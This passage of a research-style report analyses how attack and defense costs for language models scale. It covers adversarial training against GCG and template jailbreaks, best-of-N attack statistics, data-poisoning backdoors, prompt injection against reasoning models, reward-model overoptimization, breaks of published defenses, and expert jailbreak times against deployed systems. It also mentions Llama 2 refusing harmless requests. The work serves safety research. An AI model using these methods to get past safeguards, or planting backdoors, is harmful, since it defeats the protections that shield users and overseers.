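| 100 times larger | 20,000 | 5,657 | 0.28 |

A defender gains on the attacker by increasing model size and training budget together, but falls behind by only adding training to the same model. After two more tenfold increases in size, the attacker's relative compute requirement would be 1.60, meaning the attacker would have to use more compute than the defender. This requirement can rise because larger models learn more from each round of training. The extra compute needed to run a larger model wouldn't change it alone, since that increases by about the same proportion for both sides.

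If the observed trend continued, growth would favor attackers at first and defenders later, as in OD-scaling, although defenders would gain the advantage by enlarging the model rather than by covering every route. But the trend would have to continue a long way. The largest models the researchers adversarially trained had 11.6 billion parameters (Pythia) and 7 billion (Qwen2.5), and a chatbot can fail in many more ways than a two-label classifier.

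In an October 2024 talk on the same project, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, said that the attacker's compute rose in proportion to the defender's, which would be a slope of 1. He also said that defense took orders of magnitude more compute than attack, and that model size didn't change the balance much. In the paper published in 2025, the slope is less favorable to defenders, but the effect of model size is more favorable to them. Because a few months of further work can change both findings, a forecast for models hundreds of times larger is very uncertain. Gleave also pointed out that larger models are more valuable to exploit, so attackers may be willing to put more resources into attacking them.

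The results also depend on which compute is counted. The defender's total includes adversarial training but not pretraining, which uses far more compute. Leaving out pretraining is reasonable for a company that would have built the larger model anyway, but not for one choosing a larger spam filter only for its security. The attacker's total covers an attack on one input, whereas a developer trains a model once to protect it against all attackers. The results are therefore better evidence of how the advantage shifts with scale than of which side has it.

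### When the attack changes

Developers rarely know which attack they will face. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, models of all sizes that were trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. Models trained against RandomToken gained much less protection from GCG, especially the larger ones.

Moving the attack text was a harder test, because all the training attacks had come at the end of the prompt. When the researchers inserted the text 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model size was reliably robust. They ran that test only once per model because it was expensive, but the failure is striking because only the position of the attack had changed. The slope was also worse for the defender whenever the attack differed from the one used in training.

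Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three of them on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The classifiers could then handle patterns with other shapes, but not other colors.

Training against one kind of attack can make another kind work better. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. With the extra training, the success rate fell from 98% to 75% for an attacker model that kept rewording its requests, but rose from 36% to 67% for GCG, an attack that produces gibberish.

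### What the defender pays as models grow

The released data from the classifier experiments made it possible to measure the defender's costs more precisely. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, registered a method before looking at the results, then calculated how much compute each Pythia model had needed to bring the attack success rate on spam down to 10%. Across eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the cost grew as

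defense compute = constant × N^0.60,

where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defense compute. Its pretraining took ten times as much, so defense fell as a share of pretraining, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

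Part of this result may come from the training setup. Small models went through more rounds, and the attacks they trained on grew stronger more slowly, which probably inflated their compute use and made the exponent look smaller than it is. The four smallest models, the only ones trained for the same number of rounds, gave an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the setup affected the result.

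Every model also faced the same attack, GCG with 128 steps. Canale's exponent describes only what it takes to withstand a fixed attack, so it can't show who gains when attackers respond. The slopes below 1 in the original study suggest that defenders would have to increase training by a larger factor than attackers increase their steps. With a slope of 0.5, a defender would need four times as much training to offset a doubling of attack steps.

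Canale also gives a reason to distrust extrapolation from small models. Suppose the compute needed for defense has two parts. One grows as N^0.5, and the other, which is only 1% of the total for a small model, grows as N^1.2. Over the first tenfold increase in size, the total grows with an exponent of about 0.52, so the second part is barely noticeable. After a thousandfold increase, the second part is more than half of the total, and the exponent eventually approaches 1.2. Defense compute would then grow as a share of pretraining compute instead of shrinking. In the Pythia data the exponent did seem to rise with size, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

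More efficient training could help the defender. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies latent adversarial training, which creates attacks by altering the numbers inside a model instead of searching for words. Generating these attacks can take about two-thirds of the training compute. The paper's method generates them on a trimmed copy of the model and updates only a tiny part of the full one, which cut the compute for each training step by about 30%, with some loss of robustness. Even without that loss, the saving would allow only 42% more training. At a slope of 0.5, this would increase the compute an attacker needs by about 19%, a one-time gain. A method that changed the slope would help the defender far more. Most other defenses, such as separate filters, have not yet been through this kind of scaling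 test.

### What the attacker pays as models grow

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to attack chat models. They tried 200 harmful requests on three sizes of Qwen2.5, allowing up to ten steps per request. Their template attack wraps a request in one of eight ready-made disguises, such as a role-play or a simple code, chosen at random. The table compares this attack with GCG. Compute is the average per request, in trillions of operations, at the point where half the requests had succeeded.

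| Parameters | GCG: compute | GCG: success after ten steps | Templates: compute | Templates: success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. Attacking it with GCG cost 20 times as much, mostly because a larger model costs more to run. Attacking it with templates cost only 2.8 times as much and still worked almost every time. These totals include the model that judged the answers, which costs the same whatever the target's size and makes up a much larger share of the total for templates than for GCG.

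An attacker who can choose will use the method that takes fewer resources, so the 20-fold increase overstates the protection that size provides. A defense achieves little by making some attacks harder if another working attack still takes few resources.

Attackers can also save compute by optimizing strings on a small model and using them against a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, then tried the resulting strings on a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The strings worked for 15% of the requests. That is far below the success rate on the small model, but it might be enough for an attacker who needs only one of many requests to work.

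Training made more difference than size in some of these tests. Tulu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters, was trained in several stages after pretraining. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage and 90% after the last, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The same attack's success rate differed by only 5 percentage points between the Qwen2.5 models, despite their 15-fold difference in size.

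These experiments concern compute spent before release and by the attacker, and a developer can also give a model more compute while it answers.

### An attack whose cost doesn't grow

Some attackers tamper with the training data instead of the prompt. They can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase, by putting documents on the public web for a developer to collect. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text, so the attacker must supply more documents.

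Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. The documents taught the model a harmless backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

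Poisoning a larger model doesn't require more malicious documents, and a larger training dataset gives the attacker more places to insert them. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so a planted behavior may not last.

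A backdoor is much easier to remove when the defender knows its trigger. In a separate experiment, Canale planted a backdoor in five sizes of Qwen2.5. If the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but otherwise it survived safety training at four of the five sizes.

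## Repeated attempts, longer reasoning and stronger attackers at the time of use

Once a developer has released a model, an attacker can simply keep trying. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a defense fails once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts has a 90% chance of finding no failure, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. Halving the failure rate only doubles the attempts the attacker needs for the same chance, to about 2,000. Adding a second filter that also fails once in 1,000, independently of the first, reduces the rate to one in a million, so the attacker needs about a million attempts.

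Real filters seldom fail independently. Developers often train them on the same collections of attacks or build them from similar models, so a wording that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. Suppose the second filter misses one attack in 1,000 overall, but half of those that have already got past the first. Adding it then only halves p, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. An attacker can also search for prompts that get past both filters instead of choosing them at random.

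Limiting attempts also helps defenders. If a company closes an account after 100 failed attempts, each account gives the attacker about a 10% chance of success, and the attacker needs ten accounts to get back to 63%.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

It is much harder to get a model to answer some requests than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute an attacker needed could differ about fivefold between categories of harm, even for the same model. An average over many requests therefore doesn't follow the simple formula.

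In 2024 Hughes and colleagues described best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes small random changes to a request and tries the results until one works. They found that the average success rate over many requests followed a power law in the number of attempts, k:

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that still fails, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about the same factor.

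This is much slower than the simple formula predicts, because for any one request the chance of continued failure, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average chance of failure falls more slowly because a few requests are very hard. The table shows this with three invented requests.

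| Attempts | Easy (p = 10%) | Medium (p = 1%) | Hard (p = 0.01%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a power law with exponent b appears only if the number of requests with a very small p is proportional to p^(b − 1). Their data on 159 harmful requests fitted this account, which also explains why Llama 3 8B was the one model that didn't follow a power law. Every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

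A developer can use the same reasoning to predict the effect of a large attack from a small test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They derived the rule

share resisting N attempts = share resisting n attempts × (n ÷ N)^α.

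When α is smaller, more requests are very hard and the attacker progresses more slowly. If 40% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 13% should still fail after 1,000 attempts and 4% after 10,000. If α is 0.2, the figures are 25% and 16%.

Feng and colleagues tested the rule with three attack methods on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. From 100 attempts per request, the rule predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate directly, was off by 12 points. The simpler method predicts that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, although further attempts might.

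The attack that works best on one attempt may not work best over many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than prompts from a model trained to write attacks. The random changes overtook the trained model's prompts within 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the prompts. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt could underestimate those that succeed more often when repeated.

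Two later papers give reasons to doubt the law. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100. A single Beta distribution can't represent this split, so the researchers added a group of requests with no chance of success. If such a group exists, an attacker's success rate levels off below 100%. Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found a deviation in the other direction. In his model, every request has some chance of success and the exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts, so a fixed power law underestimates the success of very large attacks. Fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, the model predicted results for 10,000. But he tested open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a user of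 a commercial chatbot can't do.

Small tests can't settle this disagreement. A request that has failed on all 100 attempts could still have a 3% chance of success on each one. A tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 10,000.

Whichever curve is right, when p is small, a developer who cuts it tenfold for every request forces attackers to make ten times as many attempts. Growth on both sides then favors the developer only if cutting p tenfold takes less than ten times the spending. An attacker who would accept any of several harmful answers can also avoid the hard requests, and so gains little from the slow part of the curve.

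### Giving the model more time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can give them more compute to write more steps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra compute protects a model from attacks. The study used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks it tested.

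In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Longer attacks worked more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. A little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, because the model needed some to multiply the correct answer by seven. Hidden instructions on web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

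Extra reasoning helped much less when the rules were vague. An attacking program that could reword harmful requests soon succeeded, however long the model reasoned. The program often removed the obvious bad intent, leaving a question that the model's rules arguably allowed it to answer, so more time to apply those rules was little help.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. For each level, the middle column gives the share of prompts found at other levels that also worked there.

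| Reasoning level | Prompts that carried over | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

If the attempts were independent, these averages would mean that p fell from about 9% to 4%, which only about doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. The table gives reasoning levels as settings, not amounts of compute, so it doesn't show how much extra compute this improvement took. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning also adds to the compute needed for every answer, including those to honest users. Zaremba and colleagues suggest saving the highest levels for high-stakes situations.

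An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt in the study got o1-mini to think less, which made other attacks more effective, though o1-preview was harder to fool this way. Developers can watch for reasoning that is unusually short or unusually long. In most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker might try to cause such loops.

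The benefit also depends on who can see the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with reasoning limits between 100 and 16,000 tokens. The results resembled OpenAI's when judged by final answers. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest, while resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

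When the researchers judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20%. The formula for repeated attempts explains why, since if each token has some small chance of revealing a secret or stating something harmful, a longer text is more likely to do so at least once.

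How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer leaves it out, whereas an injected instruction that the model considers and then rejects may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem, because some models use tools while they reason and could take a harmful action before reaching an answer. Attackers have also found ways to get models to repeat hidden reasoning.

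### Why reasoning helps some models more than others

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning did much less against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on one set of images succeeded 46% of the time initially and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. A model that misperceives a picture will reason from that mistake, and McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra compute helps only if the model can already make some sense of the altered input.

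They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. The attack adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen, such as calling a soccer ball a cube. The researchers told the model to trust a correct written description over the picture, and repeated the description up to five times, as a crude way to add compute.

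When large changes to the image were allowed, the attack on the untrained version took an average of 6.2 steps without this instruction and 7.4 with it repeated five times. For the most heavily trained version, the average rose from 25.4 to 63.2. For the lightly trained version, it rose only from 6.7 to 9.2 with large changes, but from 18.8 to 27.2 with smaller changes, which were closer to those used in its training.

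Reasoning in words showed a similar pattern. On 200 altered photographs, it raised the accuracy of the most heavily trained version from 62% to 73%. Among much larger models without this training, one with 72 billion parameters improved only from 13% to 18%, and one with 90 billion improved only from 27% to 27.5%. In another example, a reasoning model had to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. After adversarial training of the part that processes images, the model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. Without that training, it concluded that there was no snout and answered incorrectly.

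If this holds more widely, training and reasoning multiply each other's effects, so a developer who relies on only one may gain little. However, the evidence comes mostly from images and fairly small models, and OpenAI's text results show that reasoning can help without special training when the attack is easy to recognize.

### When the attacker is a more capable model

An attacker can also use a better attacking model instead of making more attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. It measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and allowed up to 25 attempts on each of 50 harmful requests.

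More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. Success depended on the gap between the two:

ln(successes ÷ failures) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where the gap is the attacker's ln(right answers ÷ wrong answers) on the exam minus the target's. The numbers are medians over most of the targets. The table works out four cases.

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted attack success |
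|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

If both sides improve equally, the gap between them and the predicted success rate stay the same, which would be neither offensive nor defensive scaling. This result follows partly from the formula, which depends only on the gap, but a curve fitted to one family of models also predicted the success rate of attacks on newer commercial models well. A deployed model that never changes would become steadily easier to attack as better attacking models appear.

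Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast the success of human attackers, whom they assigned an exam score of 89.8%. By their formula, people would succeed on about 11% of requests against a model that scores 95%, and on less than 1% against a model that scores 99%. This forecast is fragile because an exam with a maximum score can't measure how far a model has moved beyond it, and because people who attack models for a living may have skills that the exam doesn't test.

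The biggest weakness of the formula is that general ability may be a poor measure of skill at attacking. In Go, a program that loses to amateurs learned to beat a superhuman opponent because it trained only for that. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specialized training could break their pattern, but note that models trained to attack one target often do poorly against newer targets.

General ability is also an imperfect measure of defense. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. Some of that robustness came with overcaution, since Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten leading models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests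 against six of them, and a model's size didn't predict how well it resisted. Attacks on the more resistant models took 130 to 240 queries per request.

The abilities that make a good attacker seem to depend on the attack. In the jailbreak study, success was most closely related to scores on social-science questions, perhaps because persuasion and an understanding of people help. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested recent models on prompt injection and found that the better attackers also tended to be better at finding and demonstrating flaws in source code. Making a model better at security work may therefore also make it better at attacking other AI systems.

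AI agents can also improve attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed methods that succeeded up to 80% of the time against a safety filter that existing methods beat less than half the time. Other methods they developed also worked on a model the agents had never practiced on. Developers can run the same kind of search before releasing a model. Whichever side can act on its findings sooner will gain more, and attackers only have to use a weakness, whereas developers have to fix it.

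### When the target is a judge

Sometimes the system under pressure is a judge that scores other models' answers. Reward models, for example, predict how much people would like an answer, and developers use them to choose between answers and to train chatbots. A search for high scores finds good answers but also bad ones that the judge overrates, so it acts as an attacker even though nobody intends an attack.

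Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human opinion and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to each question, kept the one that a small judge scored highest, and checked its quality with the large one. As n grew, true quality rose and could later fall while the small judge's score kept rising. The results fitted

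gain in true quality = d × (u − v × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would usually write, u is the initial benefit of selecting, and v is how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce that benefit. Quality peaks at d = u/(2v).

With larger judges, quality kept improving through more of the search. Larger judges make fewer and smaller mistakes, so a search has to sample more answers before it selects mainly for those mistakes. Because d grows so slowly with n, a modest improvement in the judge can greatly increase the number of answers at which quality peaks. In an invented example with u at 1 and v at 0.25, quality peaks at about 150 answers. If a better judge reduces v to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400. This advantage is smaller against a chatbot trained directly on the judge's scores, since training can change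 its answers much more than any practical amount of sampling can.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that more capable judges agreed more closely with a separate, trusted judge. Better judges picked stronger attacks when the attacker could submit only one prompt, but the choice of judge made almost no difference when all 25 prompts counted, because a successful prompt then counted whether or not the judge had recognized it.

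More recent work shows that a weak judge can badly mislead safety researchers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on eight attacks against three models. One attack translates requests into less widely used languages. It succeeded 96% of the time according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In a sample of 50 responses from one target model, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

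Nguyen and colleagues then gave Llama 2 50 undisguised harmful requests. It refused all of them when asked once, according to both judges. When asked 100 times each, it failed at least once on every request according to the phrase-matching judge, and on half of them according to the language-model judge.

Even the lower figure may be too high, because the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. If a judge flags one in 200 harmless answers as harmful, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 39% of the time. Researchers would have to check the flagged answers by hand to know how many were harmful. A developer can also use these checks to train the judge on its mistakes, but whoever runs the next search will then look for new ones.

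## Red-team tests of published defenses and deployed AI systems

Red-teamers attack defenses that other people designed and products already in use. These targets are much closer to the ones real attackers face than the models researchers usually build to study scaling. However, red-teamers seldom know how many resources the defender used, while scaling studies usually control this for both sides.

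### Twelve published defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses for language models, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they tuned the attack method they expected to work best, such as search or reinforcement learning.

| Approach | Defenses | Success of tuned automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions or markers to the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
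| Train the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Screen text with a separate filter | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Run a hidden check for tampering | 2 | Above 80% for one, 95% for the other |

These figures show how little the original tests had revealed. For example, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while a tuned search succeeded 96% of the time. For the defenses that only changed the prompt, the researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defense and those that worked without it. The tests differed from one defense to the next, so the figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

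The filters failed partly because successful injections often look like ordinary office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages. The search could see each filter's confidence score, which most outsiders can't. But human contestants also got 123 injections past the filters at their strictest setting. Combining several filters didn't stop the tuned attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

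One of the hidden checks, MELON, runs an AI assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless dummy task on the second run. If the assistant takes the same actions both times, something in the text it read is probably controlling it. A search that used no knowledge of this method beat it 76% of the time, because some injected instructions happened to work only on the real run. A search that used full knowledge of the method beat it 95% of the time, so keeping the design secret would have helped somewhat, but not nearly enough.

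### Why it matters who moves second

Testing a defense against fixed attacks lets the designer choose after the attacker, which reverses the usual order. Suppose attack A succeeds 1% of the time against the first of two defenses and 95% of the time against the second, and attack B does the opposite. A designer who knows the test will use attack A can choose the first defense and report an attack success rate of 1%. But if the designer has to release that defense before the attacker chooses, the attacker can study it, choose attack B and succeed 95% of the time.

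The same thing happened earlier with image classifiers, where researchers regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defenses that others had published at leading conferences. Adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks against the model throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language-model defenses are now worse than tests of image defenses were a decade ago.

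A published defense stays the same after someone breaks it, because its designers have finished the paper, but a company that runs its own model can respond by blocking the attack, closing the attacker's account or adding another filter. The attacker then tries again, so a single break matters less than how long the next one takes to find and how quickly the company can fix it.

### Whether a defense can break, and at what price

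Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break. They justify this by analogy to cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure only if breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. By that standard, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure.

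That standard is fair for a claim that a defense stops attacks, but too strict for judging whether a defense is worth having. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, and the other refuses nine times before writing it. If a test allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as many attempts. Engineers rate safes and ciphers by the work needed to break them, and many attackers will give up if a jailbreak takes more effort than it is worth.

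The results for the 12 defenses therefore show that an attacker with ample resources can win, but not how much an attack requires. They also can't show how that requirement would change if both sides used more resources. The defenders were mostly small research teams who used whatever resources their project allowed and then stopped.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) adds that researchers judge attacks and defenses by different standards. An attack paper needs only one success, perhaps against one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense paper has to show that a method works across many models and attacks without making the system slow or unhelpful. If a defense has a 95% chance of holding against each of 20 unrelated kinds of attack, it has a 36% chance of holding against all of them.

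This difference is partly real, because a real attacker also needs only one way in. But it can make defenders look weaker in the published record than they are. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security, and found a larger gap in another set of surveys. Companies have good reasons to keep their defenses private, while researchers who find an attack usually want to publish it. However, paper counts are weak evidence of who is winning, and a field that doesn't yet understand its weaknesses may need more work on attacks.

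### How long experts take to break a deployed model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems, often with their developers' cooperation. The universal jailbreaks it has found produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The increase in jailbreaking time from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models concerns only biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first model with an attack that was already public, while the experts testing the second had to invent one. Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, which makes the increase look much narrower.

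More recent tests concern hacking. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that testers of the next model, GPT-5.6, often developed jailbreaks within hours, and that some of these let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

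| Model | Harmful requests | Expert time for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, six months on | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| Davies's example | Biological | About 5 hours |
| Davies's example | Other topics | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

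These times are only a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. OpenAI gave the institute privileged access to GPT-5.6, which probably made the work faster than it would be for an ordinary user. A novice would take far longer than a professional. The times also exclude the years the team spent building tools and learning what works.

The testers have also become more skilled. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. If the 2026 team needs six hours to break a model, the 2024 team might have needed several days or failed. The time to break can therefore stay constant while both sides improve, as can the yearly success rate. To measure the defenders' improvement separately, the institute could save its old tools and methods and run them against new models, as biologists do with frozen phages.

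In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automates some of this expert skill and produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once an expert's method is automated, hours of expert work are no longer a good measure of the effort an attack takes, and testers have to count queries and computing power instead.

### No breaks in one test, breaks within hours in another

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach a different conclusion about some of the same models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, that can combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least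 one of five areas, such as biological or cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77% against Grok and from 2% to 46% against Gemini. The experts mainly exploited the same weak areas more effectively, since their attacks did best in the areas where random attacks also did best. Expertise did not change the number of combinations that worked against the two stronger models.

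FAR.AI ran these tests in the week of July 13, 2026. A few days earlier, OpenAI had published that AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Amazon researchers had broken the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities.

Both sets of results can be right. FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which researchers prepare in advance and don't adjust to the model's replies. AISI's experts had privileged access and could adapt their attacks to what they saw. OpenAI had also worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported. A model can therefore resist the attacks that most people could assemble from public sources and still be jailbroken by a skilled team in an afternoon.

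Even among static attacks, 1,000 random tries without a break don't rule one out. If the tries were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, with 95% confidence. That would be up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks out of 100 million combinations. This is why FAR.AI gives $14,000 as the least an attacker using its method would probably have to spend, rather than as the price of a break.

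### Are defenders gaining, or only guarding a few topics better?

FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok is the clearest sign that defenses can improve in one area without improving in others. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.

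Some topics are easier to guard than others. The AI Security Institute points out that a company can block requests more strictly when few people have a harmless reason to make them. Hardly anyone needs instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers regularly need to find flaws in code. Their requests look much the same as those from people who plan to exploit the flaws. Companies also build some filters for a single topic, and these don't block harmful requests on other topics.

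The strongest developers have nevertheless extended their protection beyond biology. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in any of its five areas for the latest Claude and GPT models, or for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 before them. Cyber jailbreaks that take experts hours are also harder to find than the 10-minute jailbreaks in Davies's example, although his other topics may not have included hacking. Defenses at these companies therefore seem to have improved on several of the most dangerous topics, but there is much less evidence of improvement on ordinary harmful requests.

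These gains came mainly from money and work. In data from a public contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute credits better safety training, faster fixes and additional monitoring, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that check conversations for harmful content as they happen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits this account. When OpenAI tested its models against jailbreaks without their outer protections, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The new product was harder to break mostly because of the protections around the model.

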